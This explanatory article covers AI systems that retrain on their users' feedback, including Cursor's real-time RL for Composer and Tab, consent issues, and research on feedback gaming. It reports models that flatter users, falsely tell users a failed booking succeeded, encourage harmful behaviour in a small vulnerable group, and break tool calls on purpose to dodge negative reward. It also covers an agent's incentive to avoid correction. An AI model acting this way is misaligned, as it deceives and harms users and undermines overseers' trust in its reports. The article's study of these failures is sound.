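# Consent and oversight when deployed AI systems learn from their users' feedback

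## How does a deployed AI system learn from its users?

Most AI models stop learning before they are released to the public. A company trains a language model on a large body of text, refines it with the help of paid raters, releases it, and then leaves it unchanged until the next version is ready, often months later. A live learning system, by contrast, is an AI system in use whose behaviour changes with what its users say and do. The company records how people respond to the model, uses those responses to train it further, and releases the updated model to the same people.

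The practice is older than today's chatbots. In 2022 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described a recommendation system called Monolith that kept training after release, so that users' reactions to one set of items changed what it showed them next. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a blog essay from the same year, treated the ByteDance paper as an early sign of a wider shift. Language models were updated much less often at that point. The essay's example of a model meant to keep up with current events got a new version only every couple of months.

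Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published a detailed account of using the method in a language model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company retrains Composer, the model that writes and edits code at a programmer's request. SpaceX bought Cursor that August, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and the editor was called Grok Build by the end of November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The documents on Composer's training use the name Cursor.

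### From a reaction to a new checkpoint

The loop starts with a decision about what each reaction is worth. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. The reward is a number, so somebody has to write a rule that turns behaviour into numbers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gave a simplified version of such a rule for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

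0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Nobody programs the 25% threshold into the model. It follows from the chosen numbers, and other numbers would give an assistant that interrupts more often or less. (The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.)

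The next step changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. The model picks its outputs with some randomness, so it tries different things in similar situations, and training then favours whatever earned more. The standard formula is

∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward it earned, π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to that suggestion, and J is the average reward that training tries to raise. The symbol ∇ stands for a direction in which to nudge the weights, and E for an average over many cases. In words: for each suggestion, find the nudge that would make it more likely, multiply by the reward (a negative reward reverses the nudge), and average.

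The average is only correct for suggestions that the current model produced, so earlier data become outdated once the weights change. To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the altered model and see how people react to it. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint (one saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Training this way therefore requires people to use intermediate versions of the model throughout the day.

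Cursor trains Composer in the same kind of loop. The editor records how users interact with the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and converts them into reward signals. The training system uses these to calculate an adjustment to all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it has not become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can encounter several new versions of Composer in a day.

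One of those tests is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a collection of tasks from real coding sessions by the company's engineers. Cursor also tests code quality and how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions. All of these tests run without live customers, so they can miss a change that only matters in real use.

To measure real use, Cursor ran an A/B test, a comparison in which users randomly get one of two versions and the company measures their responses. The test covered Composer 1.5 behind "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model on the user's behalf. Jackson and colleagues reported these changes:

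| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and they are hard to judge because the post gives no base rates, sample sizes or margins of error. A reward built from user responses would also draw on reactions like kept edits and annoyed follow-ups, so an improvement in them shows that training moved the model towards its target, but not that the target was a good one. Cursor and OpenAI have both had problems with their targets. Cursor's Composer found unintended ways to earn reward, and an OpenAI update to GPT-4o flattered its users.

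The Tab figures are better evidence for the method. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). In that case, the programmers whose keystrokes trained the model benefited, because they got about the same amount of help with a fifth fewer interruptions.

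### Why companies want live data

Companies use feedback from ordinary users partly because it costs less. Paid raters charge for their time, while users' reactions are a by-product of a service the company already runs. User feedback is also plentiful, as Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. But Interconnects ranked signals from everyday use below the curated judgments of paid raters, and noted that the better kinds of feedback are scarcer.

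People are also hard to simulate. Composer does much of its learning in artificial coding environments, where the training system sets a problem, has the model attempt it several times, and adjusts the weights according to the quality of the solutions. It is fairly easy to copy a programmer's computer but much harder to imitate the programmer, who gives vague instructions and changes course halfway. Even the length of a real request is easy to get wrong: the median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor compared it with. Developers can train a second model to play the user, but its errors then become part of what the first model learns.

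Cursor's method depends heavily on having users, as an attempt to copy it shows. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the Tab loop, built from a freely available editor plug-in and training software. The team didn't have enough programmers to supply feedback, so it used another AI model to score the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9. This is decent evidence that the training loop works, but it doesn't show how people would have reacted to the suggestions.

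### Explicit and implicit feedback

User feedback is any user response that a company uses to train its AI system. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgment, such as keeping an edit, deleting it, or asking the same question again. Requests for explicit feedback can interrupt users, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in two large sets of chat logs. Training on the content of users' reactions, beyond whether they were positive or negative, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

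Even an ordinary reply can serve as a signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, and then has to write back that they had said yes or no only. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes the model's original answer and asks, token by token, how probable each piece would have been had the model already seen the complaint:

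log π(token | question, complaint) − log π(token | question)

Where the difference is negative, hindsight makes that piece of the answer less likely, and training discourages it. The user never rated anything.

Somebody still has to decide what a given behaviour means, and the decision can be crude. RLinf's version of the loop treats a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer was still reading it or had picked up the phone. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns on the job, calls behaviour a biased signal for similar reasons, though it also cites earlier work in which implicit signals were more useful than explicit ratings. It recommends ignoring unclear reactions and trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

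Coding is a favourable case for learning from users because a programmer can run the code. Conversation is less favourable because a person may continue for many reasons other than the quality of the last reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a chatbot whose developers trained small models to predict user reactions, including emoji and requests for a new answer. They ended up relying on predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue, which they used to select training examples. They described how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question.

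Users know they are sending the company feedback when they click a thumbs-up, but they may not realize that deleting a line of code can also serve as feedback.

Feedback gets rarer as AI agents take on longer jobs. In March 2026 Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They expected the resulting feedback to be "crisper", since the user would judge a finished outcome instead of a single edit. That seems right only to the extent that the user can inspect the outcome, and a day's worth of code is harder to inspect than ten lines. Longer jobs also make training harder. Cursor, writing about Composer 2.5, noted that one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it difficult to work out which steps contributed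 to the single reward at the end. The trend has continued with the successor described in Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7*, whose reinforcement learning concentrated on problems that take many hours. The announcement does not mention real-time learning from users, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs.

### Retraining, memory and data for a later model

People use the phrase "it learns from you" for at least three different arrangements. Retraining, as in Composer's loop, changes the weights, and so changes the model for everyone who receives the new checkpoint. A memory feature leaves the weights as they are. The software stores a note, such as that this user likes short answers, and adds it to the model's input at the start of the next conversation. The note affects only that user, and its effect ends when the user deletes it. The third arrangement is correction within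 a conversation, as when the model uses the complaint about the yes-or-no answer to correct itself. That complaint affects other users, for better or worse, only if the company trains on it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, similarly distinguishes techniques that leave a model unchanged from training that changes it permanently.

A company can also collect data and use it later to train a different model. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, is an example. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), since updated to cover Grok 4.6, lists anonymized Cursor workflow data among the new model's additional training material, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives the purpose as better coding and agentic performance. Neither document specifies whether the data included users' reactions or only their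 work. Grok 4.6 is also the default model in SpaceXAI's add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel, so data from programmers may have helped train a tool for people who don't write code.

### Who is in the loop, and what consent would involve

A person can be a source of feedback, whose reactions train such a system, or an exposed user, who works with the model as it changes. Exposed users may change along with the model. Interconnects pointed out in 2022 that a system that repeatedly prompts people could eventually shift how they behave elsewhere. Most users of Composer would be both sources of feedback and exposed users.

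A non-participant is someone who has declined to supply feedback but may still use the system or be affected by it. Examples include a programmer who has switched off data sharing but still receives the checkpoint trained on colleagues' reactions, and one who refuses to use the editor but has to maintain code produced with it. RLinf suggests starting online training with users who opt in. This limits exposure at first, but under its scheme a model whose output is accepted more often is then released for general use.

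Non-participants could end up in a more awkward position in workplaces. Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations by training on their staff's interactions. In a firm with thirty programmers, a tool that all thirty use might then pick up the habits of the ten whose reactions it was trained on.

Informed consent, an idea from medicine and from research on people, is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what will happen, what the risks are, and that they may refuse or withdraw. A system that learns while in use complicates each of these conditions.

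Disclosure would include telling people which reactions count as feedback, what the reward encourages, and how often the model changes. The organisation could not describe next week's model, because that model depends on feedback nobody has given yet.

Understanding means that the person has taken in the information. A company can disclose everything in its terms of service and still have users who don't realise that undoing an edit may train the model.

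Consent is voluntary if the person can refuse without pressure or penalty. This depends more on who is asking, and on what else the person could lose by refusing, than on the software.

Withdrawal means that a person can change their mind later. A company can fairly easily stop collecting that person's feedback, and it can delete a stored preference or a log that it has not yet used. Removing the effect of feedback it has already trained on is harder, because each update blends many people's reactions into small changes across all the weights, so no separate piece of the model holds one person's contribution.

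## Why can training for users' approval work against users?

Let f be the feedback that a response earns, and w its real value to the user. A developer would like to raise w, but training can only raise f, because f is what the company records. The two often move together, since a programmer who keeps an edit usually has a reason to. But

f = w + (f − w)

so a response can earn a high reward either by being good for the user or by being overrated. Training that maximises the average of f favours both. Suppose somebody shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Frank criticism might be worth 0.8 to them and earn 0.5, while praise is worth 0.2 and earns 0.9. Training then makes praise more likely, though nobody at the company asked for that.

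Training an AI system to win users' approval is an everyday case of the alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue what people actually want or value when training can only reward a measurable stand-in, in this case approval. The system can learn to earn a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for reward hacking that flatters, deceives or manipulates the person giving the feedback.

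The mildest form is sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes it worse. They considered users who reveal a false belief, and models that can either agree or correct them. For gentle training, their result comes to

change in agreement rate ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

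where p is the chance that the model agreed before this training and β is how hard the training pushes. The sign depends only on the last bracket. The size also depends on p, so a model that almost never agrees with a given error gives training little to amplify. (Under harder training the averages can mislead, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards may outweigh the rest.)

To measure how often agreement with a user's mistake scores higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict human preferences. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring response from larger and larger batches increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it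 on the others. Optimising for approval therefore made answers more truthful on most questions, and caused problems only where the reward models favoured agreeing with the wrong answer. The reward models reflected general preference data, though, so the share could be higher or lower for the feedback of a particular product's users.

### Where feedback and value come apart

Users rate a reply within seconds or minutes, but the consequences of bad medical advice or a badly structured program may take months to appear. Unless someone connects the harm to the reply, the feedback used for training never reflects that harm.

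People also like agreement. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, describes how rewarding affirmation teaches a model to treat emotional support and endorsement of a belief as the same thing. A frightened person may need support but be harmed by having their belief endorsed, and a warm reply that does both can still earn a good rating.

Users can't see everything an AI system does. If an assistant fails to book a flight but reports that it succeeded, the user has good reason to give it a thumbs-up. Unlike a taste for flattery, this source of error affects careful users too. The only remedies are to let users see more of what the system does, or to delay the reward until they have.

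The last source, and the hardest to deal with, is that a response can change the beliefs or preferences the user judges it by. If a chatbot persuades someone of a conspiracy theory, that person will sincerely rate the conversation as informative.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from real ratings. It used an automated system to classify over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, looking for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgments, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. All three kinds received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. In the rarer cases where harm seemed to have already happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those whose judgments or actions had been distorted gave ratings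 well below average. The markers for the latter group often included expressions of regret. Feedback can therefore correct for harm that users notice, as it did here, but people tend not to notice when their own beliefs are false.

Each rating in the study covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People in a personal crisis may also rate a sympathetic listener highly for good reasons. The ratings don't prove that approval caused any harm, but they are what one would expect if f exceeded w in these conversations.

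Feedback may also be dishonest. Williams and colleagues include users who deliberately reward harmful behaviour in order to teach it to the model.

### A worked example with 2% of users

A gameable user is one who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback. A hypothetical example shows why a small minority of such users can matter. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, that honest answers win approval from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, and that harmful answers win approval from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones.

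| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Harmful to everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful to gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A model trained for users' approval scores highest by being honest with 98% of users and harmful to the other 2%, whose feedback can be gamed. A model that treats everyone alike scores far higher by being honest than by being harmful. Making gameable users rarer shrinks the gain from targeting them but doesn't remove it.

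The model does have to recognise them. If r is the probability that a particular user is gameable, a harmful answer earns more than an honest one when

0.6r > 0.7(1 − r)

which means that r must exceed about 54%. Starting from a base rate of 2%, a cue in the conversation would have to be about 57 times as common among gameable users as among ordinary ones. That is demanding for a single short question. It is less so for an assistant that has read somebody's messages for weeks, and Williams and colleagues did find targeting of this kind with simulated users at the 2% level.

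Would an A/B test catch it? A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each arm is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the approval rate and d the difference to detect. (It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.) With p at about 0.8 and d at 0.012, each arm needs about 18,000 users. A smaller test would probably miss the change. A test of that size would probably find it, and would report it as an improvement of 1.2 percentage points. Around 360 people in the test arm would be gameable, and the harmful answers would win about 216 extra approvals from them.

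If only 0.5% of users were gameable, an A/B test would average the effect over everyone, so the difference would fall to 0.3 points and the test would need about 285,000 users per arm. Training compares responses in similar situations, so the harmful answer keeps its full 60-point advantage among users who show the cue, although such rare users provide few examples to learn from.

A/B tests do catch a different failure, in which the reward model mispredicts what users will like. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a chatbot version, V12, that was trained until the reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. In the live test, users who engaged with the chatbot engaged 2.9% less. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The test caught the error because V12 failed to raise f itself, but it could not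 have revealed a version that raised f and lowered w.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test with at least a million prompts per arm, in which the most heavily optimised model received 28% more "Love" reactions than the baseline. The model had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people tend to send a heart when they say goodbye. Somebody had to look at the conversations to see this problem, because it did not show in the number of hearts.

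### Influence over the source of the reward

In the 2% example, the model exploits users as they are. A system could also get more approval by changing its users. Three lines of theory address this possibility.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes gaming a reward from tampering with it. A system that games the reward exploits a flaw in the existing rule, as when a chatbot says goodbye to collect hearts. A system that tampers influences the program that computes the reward, the information that program receives, or the feedback used to train it. Persuading users to expect less would be tampering with feedback. Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for both gaming and tampering. The 2019 paper uses diagrams of cause and effect to find where tampering could increase a system's reward. A system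 can have an incentive to influence something only if a causal path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. When a deployed system learns from its users' feedback, one such path runs from its actions, through the user's mind, to its reward.

Everitt and colleagues analyse several ways to remove the incentive. One is to have the system judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. Another is to reward it according to the feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Both depend on assumptions stated in the paper. An important one is that the reward function affects the world only through the system's own actions. An engineer can roughly satisfy this assumption when the reward function is a piece of software, but it is false when the reward comes from a person, because changes in a person's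 beliefs affect what they ask, buy and vote for, whatever the system does next. The second method also requires an estimate of what users would have said without the system's influence, which is hard to obtain once a company has released the system to everyone, because few uninfluenced people remain.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a system only for users' immediate reactions does not always prevent it from gradually changing users to earn more reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the population it learns from. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better either by understanding its readers or by making them more predictable. The paper calls the incentive to cause such a shift hidden when the learning method gives the system no way to detect it, and revealed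 when it does.

Researchers tested whether a learner that maximizes only its current score would give up points now for a later benefit. They used a simple game in which cooperating loses half a point now and adds one point in the next round, so such a learner should never cooperate. Under ordinary training, the learners behaved as expected. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. These learners often cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied. In a simulated news service, the same selection produced more accurate recommendations but also faster, larger changes in readers' interests. The simulation assumed that articles change interests, so it shows only that selection can speed up those changes.

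The result matters for live systems because companies also select among trained models. A developer might train on users' reactions in the first minute, then keep whichever checkpoint did best in a week-long A/B test. That choice could reward effects on users that develop over the week, even though the training rewarded only immediate reactions. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made to its own. This worked in the simple game but failed in the news simulation.

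### Whose preferences should count?

So far we have treated w, the value of a response, as fixed. But if the system can change what a user wants, it is not obvious which version of the user should decide its value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives each state of mind θ its own reward function, R_θ, so a person may judge the same action differently before and after the system has influenced them.

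The main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first exposure to conspiracy content at −100. Once converted, he values each further exposure at +100. If a system maximizes the sum of Bob's judgments as he makes them, converting him is optimal whenever it plans for three steps or more, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would want the system never to convert him, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to.

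Changing how far ahead the system plans does not settle the matter. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and leaves it no time to pay off. But it also hides delayed costs, which is why a system that only counts the next click will serve clickbait, and a longer horizon can cure that. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences count:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
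|---|---|
| The user at each moment | It pays to turn the user into someone easier to please |
| The user at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the user finally approves |
| The user at the start | Early views become fixed, even if the user would have had good reason to change them |
| The user as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help the user to develop better than that, and may still gain from unwanted influence |
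| The user at each moment, with all influence on preferences forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only permitted option |
| The user now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the user that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and pursuing its wishes may still change the user |
| Every version the user could become, none of whom may be left worse off than with inaction | Doing nothing may again be the only permitted option |

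The user-at-each-moment row most closely fits a system that learns continuously from reactions. Following the preferences the user had at the start is not necessarily safer. In the paper's counterexample, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

These are toy cases, and each proves only that a rule can fail, not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count. The difficulty hardly arises for many uses, such as programming, where users will probably want the code to run however their other preferences change. It does arise for companions, tutors and therapy chatbots, where changing the user may be the purpose of the product. Someone then has to make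 a value judgment about which influence is acceptable, and using a reward built from user feedback means making that judgment by default.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

Calling all this manipulation would normally imply a manipulator with a purpose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what the word could mean when the designers didn't intend any manipulation. They consider four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

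A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward. It may fail to act on that incentive, and a system without the incentive may still pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet. Intent, as used here, requires that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Attributing intent to a system does not imply that it is conscious or excuse its designers. Intent is hard to establish because doing so may require access to what the model predicts and what it is trying to achieve. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from open persuasion and raises the question of whether a manipulated person can consent. Assessing harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, because comparing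 people only with how they were before would count everything they learned as damage.

For a live learning system, incentive and harm are the most useful of the four. The company chose the reward, so it can work out what behavior the reward encourages, and it can investigate whether users end up worse off. Intent matters less, because a user who loses money on flattering advice is harmed whether or not the model intended it.

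### Users compared with paid raters

Models can also learn to game paid raters, who get tired, miss errors and like confident prose. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, by contrast, reveal age, mood, beliefs and troubles, and the same person then supplies the feedback. Raters who chat with the model before rating it are an exception, because they give away the same kind of information.

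Personalisation increases the difference between what users approve of and what is good for them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation, but concedes that a model could use a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities to identify appeals that would overcome their resistance, and could gradually shift their preferences in commercially useful directions.

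Users also rate answers to their own questions. Someone whose question rests on a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not have the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings by the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophantic models, but they did not test this. Sharma and colleagues offer indirect support. They used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among responses to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting more strictly by the model's scores barely changed the rate of such replies, whereas raw user ratings had tended to favour them. The comparison is weak because the prompts were artificial and the automated grader was noisy. It also gives no reason to think that curated preferences protect users, since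 selecting responses with the preference model did little to reduce disempowering replies.

Users do have advantages as judges. They know what they were trying to do, and some of them, like programmers, can check the result.

The other difference is who bears the harm. A rater who is fooled by a model's advice makes a mistake at work but doesn't act on the advice. A user who is fooled in the same way may follow it, and their thumbs-up helps train the next checkpoint to mislead other users.

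### How far the analogy with the wider alignment problem goes

Feedback gaming follows a pattern that alignment researchers worry about in much more capable systems. Training rewards a stand-in for the real goal, stronger optimisation finds the places where the stand-in fails, and the system can influence the people who are supposed to notice. Williams and colleagues argue that the root cause is imperfect feedback rather than their particular training method, and they expect better methods to make the manipulation more effective. If they are right, improvements in training alone will not fix the problem.

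Training for users' approval can produce a model that harms them even if the model has no hidden goal. Training makes responses that earned approval more common, roughly as antibiotic resistance spreads among bacteria without any planning. Much of the wider discussion concerns a different case, in which a model acquires a goal of its own, hides it during training and acts on it later. A search for secret intentions could therefore find none in a model that harms its users, and flattery alone doesn't show that a model is plotting against anyone.

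There is also less reason to expect a model that learns from one reaction at a time to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues discuss a simulated agent that is mistakenly rewarded for collecting rocks. If the agent passes by its user, the user will change the reward so that it is for collecting diamonds instead. An agent that plans ahead for changes to its own reward has an incentive to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. A model that learns from single reactions has no comparable incentive to stop its developer from restoring an earlier checkpoint. Training over longer horizons could create one, particularly if the system's actions could affect its own retraining.

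## What harm has training on user feedback been shown to cause?

In November 2024 Williams and colleagues tested whether training a chatbot for its users' approval makes it manipulative. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, freely available model that already had safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, users talked to the model and gave some conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They then trained the model on those ratings before the next round.

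Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, with no human participants. They followed prompts about how such users would react. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
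| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Almost anything except news of an error | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Conversations after which they tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: the question reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

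Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers because the model had behaved well almost everywhere at the start, although it tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave poor advice. The training method also could only reinforce replies that the model happened to produce, so small differences between mostly acceptable replies must have been enough to move the model toward harmful behaviour.

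Every user in those runs was gameable, which is implausible for therapy, where many people would thank a chatbot for talking them out of a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with mostly users who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and treat everyone else properly. This policy also wins the most approval in the 2% worked example. The background notes included hints that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and a real conversation might not contain such clear cues. But the model also targeted these users in a version where it was not told they were gullible.

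### Safeguards and tests in the simulation

The researchers mixed standard collections of safe and unsafe replies into the training data to keep the model safe, but this helped little, even when those collections made up 75% of the data.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful, whatever rating the user had given. One version of this judge worked from a written set of principles, another graded harm from 1 to 5, and a third turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking but learned to discourage the user from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

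A filter can only remove the harm its judge detects, so training then favours harmful behaviour the judge misses. The judge was poor at detecting harm in the booking and advice settings. It did better in the therapy and politics settings, but the model still learned harmful behaviour there from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

A developer who relied on standard tests would probably have missed these harms. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user had been gameable. When only 2% had been, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The harmful behaviour depended on cues from particular users, which a general test is unlikely to include. Adding safety data made the tests more misleading, because scores improved while the harmful therapy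 advice continued.

The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often endorsed deceiving people for their supposed benefit. Someone who read this reasoning might have noticed the problem, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrives at an answer.

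The experiment's relevance to real products depends on its simulated users. The researchers wrote the prompts that made those users reward harmful answers, so the results show what training does if such people exist, not whether they exist or how common they are. The advice setting was especially contrived, since users who tried the harmful thing had a good time. The models were also small. Williams and colleagues found the same effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), but the largest models in use are much bigger. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to add much harm.

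Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people from about the same time, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on raters' judgments can teach a model to mislead those raters about facts and code. Nobody repeated the experiments in the four settings with real users, which Williams and colleagues thought would be very costly and might be unethical.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

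Five months later OpenAI had a related problem with its chatbot ChatGPT, which by the company's own count had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

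The combined model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has expert testers chat with each model before release, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against users' apparent approval, and it chose to release the model.

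The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to this. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later account, its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither statement compares the update with and without the thumbs signal.

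Memory is another suspect. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, and later research supports the suspicion. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no retraining at all. (Agreement counts as inappropriate when the user's claim called for correction or at least a caveat.)

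The evidence that the A/B test failed to catch the problem is stronger than the evidence about what made the model sycophantic. OpenAI gave the sycophantic model to a sample of users and released it because they approved of it. The company has since said that it will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good. It did not say how many conversations the update affected or how many people were harmed.

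Wider use revealed the problem in about three days, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching. Three days is fairly quick for a company that had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but a system retrained every five hours, like Composer, could go through about fourteen more checkpoints in that time.

### Cursor's reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues reported two ways Composer had earned reward that Cursor did not intend. In one, Composer exploited how Cursor handled tool calls, which Composer uses for tasks such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor used to discard any training example with an invalid call, so such an example could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Training made failures with valid calls less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so broken calls became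 more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

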